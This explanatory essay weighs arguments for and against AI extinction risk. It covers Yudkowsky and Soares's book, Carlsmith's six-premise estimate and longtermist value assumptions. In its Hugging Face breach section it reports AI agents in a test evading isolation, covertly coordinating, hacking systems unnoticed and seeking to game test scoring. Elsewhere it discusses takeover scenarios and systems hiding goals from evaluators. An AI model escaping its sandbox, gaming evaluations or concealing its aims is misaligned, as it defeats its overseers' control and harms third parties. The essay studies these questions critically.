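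Alexander also concedes that progress will level off eventually, but he says nobody has a compelling argument that it will stop at the present level or just below the human one. That doesn't show the ceiling is very high. *If Anyone Builds It* needs machines that are far beyond people, whereas a machine somewhat better than the best human scientist would be consistent with Alexander's reply without surpassing people as far as people surpass ants. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviews Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is relatively unworried about extinction, partly because he suspects that the ceiling on intelligence isn't that high. Hanania has made a related argument that returns may diminish, with each further step in intelligence adding less power than the last. No experiment available today can settle how high the ceiling is.

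### Wanting things, and wanting the wrong things

Writers often use the paperclip maximiser to explain why a machine might kill people without hating them. It is an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Singal uses it this way in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. The example shows that malice isn't necessary, but it assumes a machine that already pursues one goal without limit, which is the premise a sceptic doubts.

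Pinker thinks stories of AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He argues that the two come together in people because human intelligence evolved among competing animals, but that an engineer can build a problem-solver with no ambitions. The usual reply, called instrumental convergence, is that whatever a system's goal, it will generally achieve it better with more money and computing power, and can't achieve it at all if someone switches it off. A machine could therefore seek power as a means to its goal, even if it had no wish to dominate.

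That answer works only if the system has a goal that outlasts its task. A route-finding program searches for the quickest way to the airport, but it has no further goal that would be served by stopping the driver from deleting it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies are training systems for much longer tasks. Training a system to complete a week-long project rewards it for working around obstacles and punishes it for giving up, so it ends up behaving much as if it wants to succeed. This is a good reason to expect persistence within a task, but a weaker reason to expect the lasting private goals of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, because a system can work persistently on a project and still stop when the project ends.

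Even if AI systems have lasting goals, the argument also depends on those goals being bad for people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training selects behaviour, and that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. Developers who see a helpful system can't tell whether its goal is to help or to get something that has so far coincided with helping, such as approval or high scores.

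Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was an early sympathetic critic of arguments like this. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) said that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did and still leave people today little chance of steering the outcome. He also thought the classic case for a catastrophic accident relied too heavily on thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser, in which someone states a goal in words and the machine carries it out literally. Developers don't build machine-learning systems that way. The same training shapes both what a system does and how well it does it, so developers would see a cleaning robot that wrecks the kitchen as a bad cleaning robot and keep working on it.

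In an interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), Garfinkel also disputes the inference from "most possible goals would be bad for us" to "the goals we get will probably be bad for us". He uses the example of aeroplane windows. If a plane has fifty windows and each can be open or shut, there are 2^50 arrangements, about a quadrillion, and only one has every window shut. Planes still take off with their windows shut, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random.

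Unlike an engineer, who can see whether a window is open, AI developers see only what a system does, and a more capable system may be better at recognising a test. So the comparison defeats the argument from counting but not the book's argument about training. How worrying that second argument is depends on how well researchers can learn to look inside these systems. In Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner says that technical work on the problem is going better than expected, but he still puts the probability of doom at 25%.

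In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book they are criticizing contains less evidence than its title would lead a reader to expect. A deeper problem, which the word "unfalsifiable" points to, is that bad behavior by an AI system confirms the theory, while good behavior can be explained as the system hiding its goals. The three founded a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have money at stake, but the objection is fair to put to anyone who argues this way. A proponent can answer it by saying in advance what would count as good news, as AI Futures Project did when it named readable, faithful reasoning in the first systems to automate AI research.

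### Who would win

The publisher's summary says that in a conflict between people and a superintelligence, "the contest wouldn't even be close". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduces an interview with Soares by describing existential risk as the idea that a superintelligence "could eventually break containment and destroy humanity". Neither text explains how greater intelligence would lead to victory.

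*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against this step. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and through institutions that people ran. They separate three things that outreach texts often treat as one: progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products by firms and governments. Adoption is slow, especially where errors are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers around them.

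Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago but far more power over the world, because they have better tools and organisations. AI adds to those tools, and defenders can use it too. A machine gains power largely when people give it access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand good performance on small decisions before they hand over large ones, so a paperclip maximiser with no common sense would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a steel industry.

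The book's defenders have two good replies. The first is that a machine that can break into computers doesn't have to wait for permission. The second is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could pass every small trial, since it would understand that good behaviour leads to more access. The second reply depends on the premise about lasting goals, so it won't persuade anyone who rejected that premise. The first reply doesn't depend on it, and gets stronger as AI systems get better at hacking.

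Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain why he needn't say how the machine would win. Someone playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing any of its moves in advance. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces. The same program would lose to a competent club player if it started with only a king and pawns, and people start out owning the power stations, factories and data centres. The comparison is convincing only if the machine has already acquired substantial resources, so the scenario has to explain how it gets them.

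A specific story can fill that gap, but it also gives critics something easier to attack than the premise. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, notes that the disaster story in the middle of the book comes with caveats that it is only an example. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his second reply to Alexander, opens with the darkest passage of *AI 2027*, in which the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and drones kill the survivors. He then remarks that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, is about six weeks away, although that was the year given for superhuman AI, not for the killing. The drones and bunkers make the story sound absurd, and it may well be improbable, but rejecting it does not settle whether a very capable system could overpower people in some other way.

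### Second chances

People learned to build safe boilers, aircraft and reactors partly by building unsafe ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because engineers' methods must work the first time a system is strong enough to resist correction. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but methods that work on those may fail on the stronger one. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. Short outreach texts often reduce this argument to a slogan about having only one try, without explaining why.

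In his interview, Garfinkel identifies an assumption behind the older versions of the argument, which he calls the "brain in a box" picture. In this picture, a laboratory goes from having nothing very impressive to having a machine that can outwit the world within days or weeks. If AI improves gradually instead, there will be many intermediate systems, and some will misbehave in smaller ways, which gives people a warning and something to experiment on.

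This assumption went largely unexamined for years. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a post that AI progress would probably be smoother than that. Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, says the post seems to have helped shift opinion among people who work on AI risk. He sees no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s, and says that "something went wrong, epistemically, but I'm not entirely sure what it was". *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* offers a partial explanation. Many machine-learning researchers thought the arguments too obviously wrong to deserve a detailed answer, so the people who believed them had no good critics. If specialists missed a premise this important for more than a decade, the public can't be expected to spot it in a short article.

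Gradual progress doesn't make correction certain. Intermediate systems provide useful warnings only if they fail visibly, and a developer under pressure might remove the symptom and leave the cause. AI systems that automate AI research could also compress years of progress into months, so even gradual progress might be too fast for a legislature to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that most of the delay occurs outside the laboratory. The time people have to fix mistakes therefore depends partly on where the dangerous systems operate. Hospitals and power companies adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can start using a new model in its own research the same day.

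### Whether anyone will stop

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation statement that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Such warnings usually assume that the race will continue. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the industry has taught the public to see technical advance almost as a law of nature, when it results from choices by particular firms.

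Recent events give each side some support. Singal reports that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. The notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* link to news stories about large AI companies promising at the White House to police themselves, and about China rejecting a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down. Companies can evidently hold back a product, but that is much easier than giving up a line of research. A company's promise to police itself also lasts only as long as its managers want it to.

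Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition always reduces safety. Among makers of self-driving cars, careful companies have done better than careless ones, partly because regulators and customers punished companies for crashes. That example depends on accidents being small, frequent and easy to blame on a particular company. If the first serious accident with a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no regulators or customers to respond.

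Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the premise that readers can make false, and MIRI's supplement to their book includes a draft treaty. An outreach text that presents the race as unstoppable therefore undermines its own request, and it may leave readers thinking they can do nothing. Pinker and Alexander disagree less on this question than their tone suggests. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary, finds that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight, while Alexander wants an international agreement to slow development.

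### Ants, apes and evolution

Outreach texts often use an analogy where they should state a premise. The analogy saves space and helps readers picture something unfamiliar, but readers have to work out which of its features are meant to apply to AI.

The book uses an analogy with evolution in place of the premise that trained systems end up with the wrong goals. Natural selection "trained" humans to leave descendants, but humans ended up wanting things that had usually gone along with that, such as sweet food and sex. Once they were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. AI systems might similarly acquire desires that match their developers' wishes in training but diverge from them later.

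This mechanism is real and could occur in AI training. But developers can test a system every day, change it, and train it on examples of what they want, whereas evolution had no way to detect and correct the human taste for sugar. Dog breeding is an equally good analogy and suggests the opposite conclusion. People selected wolves for their behaviour, without understanding the wolf brain, and got animals that mostly like people. A pessimist will reply that dogs never became cleverer than their breeders. The two sides then disagree about whether goals survive a large increase in ability, and they should have started with that question.

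People usually defend the premise about power with comparisons to animals. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. The analogy shows that a more intelligent species can dominate a stronger one without intending to. But people design AI systems, can test them before using them, and own the hardware they run on, whereas gorillas never had that kind of control over humans. Human dominance also took many thousands of years of accumulating tools and cooperating, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of power than to a sudden victory by a lone genius.

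Another weakness of Yudkowsky's ant comparison is that it shows how a powerful being could kill weaker ones through indifference, but not how it would wipe them out. People have been building skyscrapers for well over a century, destroying ant heaps in the process, and there are still enormous numbers of ants. The argument for human extinction also requires the premise that the machine's projects would take up nearly the whole Earth or make it uninhabitable for people. The book argues for this premise on the grounds that almost any open-ended goal can use more energy and material. A reader who accepts only the skyscraper comparison has therefore accepted much less than the claim in the book's title.

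### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. Singal writes that they found ways to communicate and coordinate that OpenAI had never anticipated, that they hacked some of OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. He describes the incident immediately before the paperclip maximiser in an article headed "Will AI Kill You?", so readers will naturally take it as evidence for the paperclip scenario.

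The incident is good evidence for some of the premises. The agents did things nobody had asked for or wanted, and they kept going past limits that should have stopped them, as one would expect if training rewards persistence. Because they succeeded against a real company, it is harder to claim that AI systems have only as much access as people choose to give them. OpenAI also failed to notice, which counts against the assumption that developers will catch early mistakes quickly.

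The breach is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting goals of their own. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk says that the agents escaped to look for solutions and hints that would help them do well on the test. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, using methods those people would have forbidden. This behaviour was misaligned and did real damage, but it did not require a plan that extended beyond the test. The agents also did not overpower any institution for long. Hugging Face discovered the attack and OpenAI contained it, so people did get a second chance.

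Kaplan, a computer scientist who lectures at Stanford, goes too far in the other direction. He tells Mounk that AI extinction is like aliens landing tomorrow, imaginable but unlikely. But companies are trying to build powerful AI, and AI has already broken into a company's computers. He could reasonably say that the breach leaves most of the argument unproved, but that wouldn't show that the danger is made up.

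How much an incident should change a reader's belief in an alarming theory depends on how likely the incident would have been if the theory were false. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that advanced AI will turn on people. She thinks a breach like this was 90% likely if that is true and 60% likely if it isn't, because badly isolated hacking tests also go wrong for ordinary reasons. Her belief should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. If she had thought such a breach only 10% likely in a world where AI stays under control, her belief should rise to 50%. Two people can therefore read the same accurate report, reason correctly, and reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how likely AI agents under human control were to cause such a breach in that test.

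## Unstated premises about what matters

Someone who accepts every factual premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still needs a value premise to conclude that governments should stop companies from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can leave it unstated because most readers already agree that it would be bad if everyone died. But other outreach texts describe the danger as the loss of humanity's potential, of trillions of future lives, or of human control over the world. Readers can't judge those losses without deciding what makes a future worth having, and people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts about AI.

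### People who may never exist

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last for millions of years. People who agree with him usually also assume that people who may never exist matter now, and that their lives would be good on balance.

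Nearly everyone accepts that we can wrong people who don't exist yet. A company that buries leaking waste today, for example, wrongs the child it poisons in 2090. But extinction would prevent that child from existing, so there would be nobody who had missed out. Some philosophers hold a "person-affecting" view, roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On that view, the child's absence may not be a loss. On a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, her absence is a loss of all the welfare her life would have contained.

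This disagreement greatly changes the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth, and estimates that include simulated people go as high as 10^58. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If the 10^16 future people count equally, it saves ten billion. So a writer who says that a tiny reduction in extinction risk matters more than any other cause is probably assuming that future people count equally.

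The calculation also assumes that future lives would be good on balance. If they would be bad on average, a totalist should prefer extinction to survival, and more strongly the more people there would have been. Whether the future would be good depends partly on facts, such as how cruel future societies will be, and partly on how much weight suffering has relative to happiness. A future with twice as much happiness as suffering is good overall if the two have equal weight, but bad if suffering counts three times as much. Animals also affect the sum. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that some people think humanity's early extinction would be an improvement because of the harm humans do to other species.

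People can also fear extinction for reasons that don't involve adding up future welfare. A person might care about the survival of languages, music or science for their own sake. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born.

### Two futures that divide people

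Nick Bostrom's influential account of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. His reason is that a technologically mature civilisation could contain vastly more good lives. Cremer and Kemp point out that, on this account, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived for another billion years in peace and reasonable comfort, sharing what it has fairly, but made no further major technological progress. Many people would be delighted with that future. Bostrom could fairly reply that putting it in the same category as extinction doesn't make the two equally bad. But a single probability of "existential catastrophe" covers both, and a reader who sees only the number will probably think of people dying.

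In one scenario, an AI system takes permanent control of governments, industry and research, and treats people kindly. They live long and healthy lives with their friends and families, but they can't overrule the system or switch it off. Some would call this a comfortable prison. Others would say that most people in history had no influence over great events, and judged their lives by their health, their work and the people they loved.

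Whether this second future counts as "severe disempowerment" depends on what "severe" describes. The future clearly qualifies if the word refers to how much power people lose, but not if it refers to how badly they fare as a result. AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and we can't tell from the median answer of 10% which reading they had in mind. A respondent who expected kind AI rulers could have given a high probability without expecting anyone to suffer.

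People may also object to losing control for two different reasons. One is that self-government matters in itself, which is a value premise. The other is that people who have given up their power have no remedy if the system stops treating them well, which is mainly a factual premise. One way to tell which reason someone holds is to ask whether they would still object if good treatment were guaranteed forever. If a text warns of disempowerment without saying which reason it relies on, readers can't tell what evidence would reassure its author.

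Benthall raises a similar problem in the blog post *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). He asks which outcomes are "similarly bad", and argues that the risk of being dominated involves different stakes from the risk of being killed. He discusses a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. The remark is memorable partly because many chickens live miserably. A well-loved dog has no more political power than a chicken, but comparing humans to well-loved dogs would frighten fewer people.

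The terms can also come apart in other ways:

| Future | Does *Homo sapiens* die out? | Is it an existential catastrophe? | Does the human species lose power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live well for a billion years without major new technology | No | Yes, on Bostrom's account | No |
| A kind AI rules and people live well | No | It depends whether self-government is part of humanity's potential | Yes |
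| AI successors with good lives replace people | Yes | Not necessarily, according to Greaves | Yes |
| A few people rule everyone else cruelly and for ever | No | Yes, on most accounts | Arguably not, since people still rule |

### Attempts at a definition

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, shows how hard it is to define existential catastrophe without taking a moral position. She starts with human extinction, but humans will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. She also thinks that replacement by another species would not necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors were intelligent and sentient. Even an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without catastrophe if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives. A parent who hears that AI threatens "existential catastrophe"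 is unlikely to suspect that the term might not cover an outcome in which her children die.

Greaves's best extinction-based definition of existential catastrophe is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". It leaves out permanent tyranny and a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence. She therefore explores a broader definition that includes any event at least about as bad as premature extinction. She concedes that this picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad, which is controversial for the reasons already given. People who reject that premise may still regard permanent totalitarian rule as an existential catastrophe, but they would need to compare it with something other than extinction.

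Another question is whether the definition of existential catastrophe should depend on what actually happens. If it means an event that destroys most of the future's value, people living under a new AI-backed dictatorship couldn't be certain they had suffered one, since the dictatorship might fall. Helping a stranger across the road could count if it led, through a long series of accidents, to tyranny a century later. Greaves suggests using expected value instead, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Helping the stranger would then not count, but people would still have to decide what makes a future valuable.

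The philosopher Toby Ord is less specific about values in his book *The Precipice*, which defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential without specifying what that potential is. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, a reply to another critic of the field, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer formulations such as Ord's avoid them. Cremer and Kemp aren't convinced. They observe that Ord's last chapter dwells on space settlement and enhanced humans, and that he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining why. They consider it an advantage that Bostrom states his values openly, because readers can see what they would have to reject.

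Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time to reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. This is a good objection to the plan as a complete method, but they concede that almost nobody wants certain futures, such as a nuclear winter. Humanity can work on preventing those without first agreeing on an ideal.

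Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so their paper was criticism from inside the field. They argue that the field's most influential approach combines three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that there is value in going beyond present human nature; total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare; and strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is sometimes the one with the best effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp call this combination "techno-utopian" and believe that few people worldwide share it. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the paper, they say they agree with parts of all three beliefs.

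Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. Neither shows what the public thinks, and Cremer and Kemp ask for more surveys. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but argue that a small group shouldn't build its own values into a risk estimate and then present the result to everyone as a finding.

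They suspect that these values also affect policy. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next century, but they complain that he recommends research on making artificial general intelligence safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Someone who thinks humanity's potential depends on advanced technology has a reason to prefer safety research to a delay or halt. But such hopes don't rule out support for a halt, since MIRI's founders also wanted superhuman AI and the institute now campaigns to stop its development.

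Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction and other catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies. Separating them would help the public too. They say the media repeatedly report Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although the two are meant to be very different. Giving the chance that everyone dies as a separate figure would make that mistake much harder.

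### "Killing everyone is bad on any view"

Many people who warn about AI would say they don't need this philosophy. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, that is 800 million deaths on average, without counting anyone unborn. Killing everyone would violate their rights, cut their lives short and cause terror and grief, so it is wrong on nearly any moral view, even for someone who thinks an empty planet would be no loss. Cremer and Kemp largely agree, since they see a strong case that people with very different values should worry about extinction.

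This is a good reply, so an outreach text warning that AI may soon kill everyone doesn't have to defend longtermism. But the reply doesn't apply when the feared outcome kills nobody. The billion years without new technology and the kind AI ruler both need a further argument, as do s-risks, in which the problem may be that too many beings are alive and suffering.

The reply also doesn't settle how much people should give up to reduce the risk. Suppose a ten-year halt in AI development would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but would also delay medical advances that would have saved ten million lives a year. If only people alive today count, the halt would save 80 million lives on average and lose 100 million. If 10^16 future people also count, it would save about 100 trillion. Two readers could accept these figures and agree that killing everyone is terrible, but disagree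 about the halt because only one of them counts people who may never exist.

People who give priority to preventing suffering must also choose which risks to work on. The philosopher Simon Knutsson's article *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* points out that measures against one risk can increase another, and that work on one takes effort away from the rest. Someone can therefore condemn any attempt to kill humanity and still think that money for preventing extinction would do more good elsewhere.

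### The 2019 guidelines

In 2019 several organisations that warn about existential risk agreed on advice for discussing some of these premises. Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, wrote it up as *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). The version dated 3 July lists endorsements from Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality, and from Bostrom, Ord, William MacAskill and Carl Shulman as individuals.

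Beckstead wanted writers to take more account of people who give priority to reducing suffering. He advised writers to highlight assumptions that such people might reject, such as that it is highly valuable for many flourishing future generations to exist, or that future lives will have positive welfare on average. He also asked them not to give the impression that the future is bound to go well if humanity survives. When cooperation conflicted with the truth, he wanted writers to put the truth first, and not to present an idea as more plausible than they believed it to be or cite work that didn't deserve it.

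This is good advice for writers, whatever their audience, and they could follow it in two sentences. But Beckstead did not intend the guidelines to be published, and anyone who wanted to share them further had to ask permission. The public, who most needed to know about the assumptions, couldn't check whether writers were following the advice.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), whose s-risk team later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote companion guidelines for people concerned mainly with suffering. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that some readers might conclude that the future will be bad overall, disregard ordinary morality and try to cause human extinction. They knew of no cases of such aggression. In the version of 10 September, they recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks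 "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They ask writers who discuss the question anyway to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments. They too put honesty before cooperation, and they don't ask anyone to lie.

Beckstead asks optimists to admit that they are assuming a good future, but the EAF guidelines discourage pessimists from explaining why that assumption might be false. Readers need that explanation to understand why the assumption is contestable. There is a reasonable case for care with material that might encourage violence, but the guidelines cover scholarly publications as well as blogs and talks.

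The most detailed public criticism came from Knutsson (2019), who had worked at EAF's research institute and was by then a doctoral student in Stockholm. He objected that people were coordinating in private over which moral ideas to discuss, and that the EAF guidelines suggested citing Beckstead and several of his colleagues. Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million in July 2019, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson says he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the foundation might not have received the money without the guidelines. He also reports that an EAF director asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and the director dropped the matter.

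Knutsson suspected that the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views, but his evidence doesn't establish this. He asked Open Philanthropy whether it had attached such a condition, and he says it answered only that it had nothing to add to the public grant page. In a separate account, he writes that EAF told him it wasn't interested in discussing the issue with him. Both organisations missed a chance to deny the suspicion.

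The Effective Altruism Foundation published both sets of guidelines at the end of 2019, in its review of the year. It presented them as a way to bring together two groups that had rarely worked with each other, and to get s-risks into the most widely read texts. It said it had a responsibility to ensure that people who took up the cause through its writings also rejected violence. It also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant in this context. Hoping for funding is different from accepting a grant with conditions. The foundation admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full guidelines sooner. By then Knutsson had already quoted the EAF guidelines in public. But readers of an article about s-risks who hadn't seen his criticism were unlikely to know that such guidelines existed,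 or that they might be why the author didn't discuss whether the future would be bad overall.

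## Writing an argument out premise by premise

The simplest way to avoid leaving a premise unstated is to write every premise in a numbered list, with the conclusion at the end. Anyone who rejects the conclusion then has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Some writers on AI risk also turn the list into an estimate by giving each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplying the probabilities.

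Suppose a nurse in Leeds wants to know how likely she is to be working in Lisbon next year. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting an interview, a 40% chance of a job offer if she gets the interview, and a 90% chance of accepting if she gets the offer. Her chance of moving is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%. For any three premises A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

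People often forget the "given" in the second step. Before the nurse applies, her chance of an offer is only 20%, because she may not get an interview. If she used 20% for that step, she would double-count the risk of not getting an interview and end up with 9%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the risk of an AI takeover by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. His argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

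Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's total was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave his own rough probabilities for the same six premises. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running total | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
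| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| 4. Some will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
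| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith explains each number, so readers can see what might change it. He is unsure about premise 3 partly because developers may be able to remove most of the dangerous tendencies by penalising them heavily in training. A system could hide its aims, but only if it cares about being deployed and can fool people who are looking for deception. His doubts about premise 4 come mainly from expecting smaller accidents first, which would give people a chance to react. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less harm than the disempowerment of all humanity. The first number comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

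The last premise depends on values as well as facts, and Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about it very much. Someone who could be content under kind AI rulers might give it a 50% probability, which would lower the overall probability to 2.7%.

Carlsmith didn't want people to take the 5% too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". He also thought he should add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises.

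In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving a reason or new numbers for the premises. He probably didn't just become more confident that such systems will exist, because even certainty about the first two premises would raise the total only to 9.9% if the other four stayed the same. He may have changed his mind about premise 5. In his replies to Soares, he says he has been thinking about revising it, because many of the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also be worlds in which it takes over completely. Raising that number from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10%, but he doesn't give this as the reason for the later change.

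The table also shows where Carlsmith and Soares disagree, which is more useful to argue about than whether the risk is 5% or 69%. Soares's numbers multiply to 69%, more than thirteen times Carlsmith's total, and most of the gap comes from premises 3 and 5. If Soares accepted Carlsmith's 40% for each of those and kept the rest of his numbers, his total would be 13%. On premise 5, he thinks few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replies that if an AI attack killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments could ban research and even threaten war against countries that kept building large computer clusters.

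Rohin Shah also tried the exercise without first looking at Carlsmith's numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, he reports getting 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He says his estimate differs slightly from Carlsmith's because he is more optimistic about possible remedies.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method lowered his overall estimate. People who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step something near 50%. Multiplying n such steps gives a total near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

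The usual example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver, a statistician, divided the path to the nomination into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 2% overall. Trump won, though that alone doesn't show the forecast was bad, because 2% events sometimes happen. The later odds are better evidence. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages, and a 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him 25%. Prediction markets gave him about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that the market odds meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those numbers might have sounded overconfident the previous summer, especially to people who had read about forecasters' overconfidence. Arbital adds that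 people who know about the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to persuade with a long list of stages.

Trump's later chances improved because whatever had got him through the early stages was likely to help him again. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's blog, makes the same diagnosis. Forecasters may know they should assume the earlier stages have happened, but they find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when they are only imagining it.

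A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose our world is either fragile or sturdy, with a 50% chance of each. In a fragile world, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and in a sturdy world each has a 10% chance. Because we don't know which world we are in, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the three 50% chances gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, our world is probably fragile, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The correct probability of all three steps is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5%, about three times the first answer.

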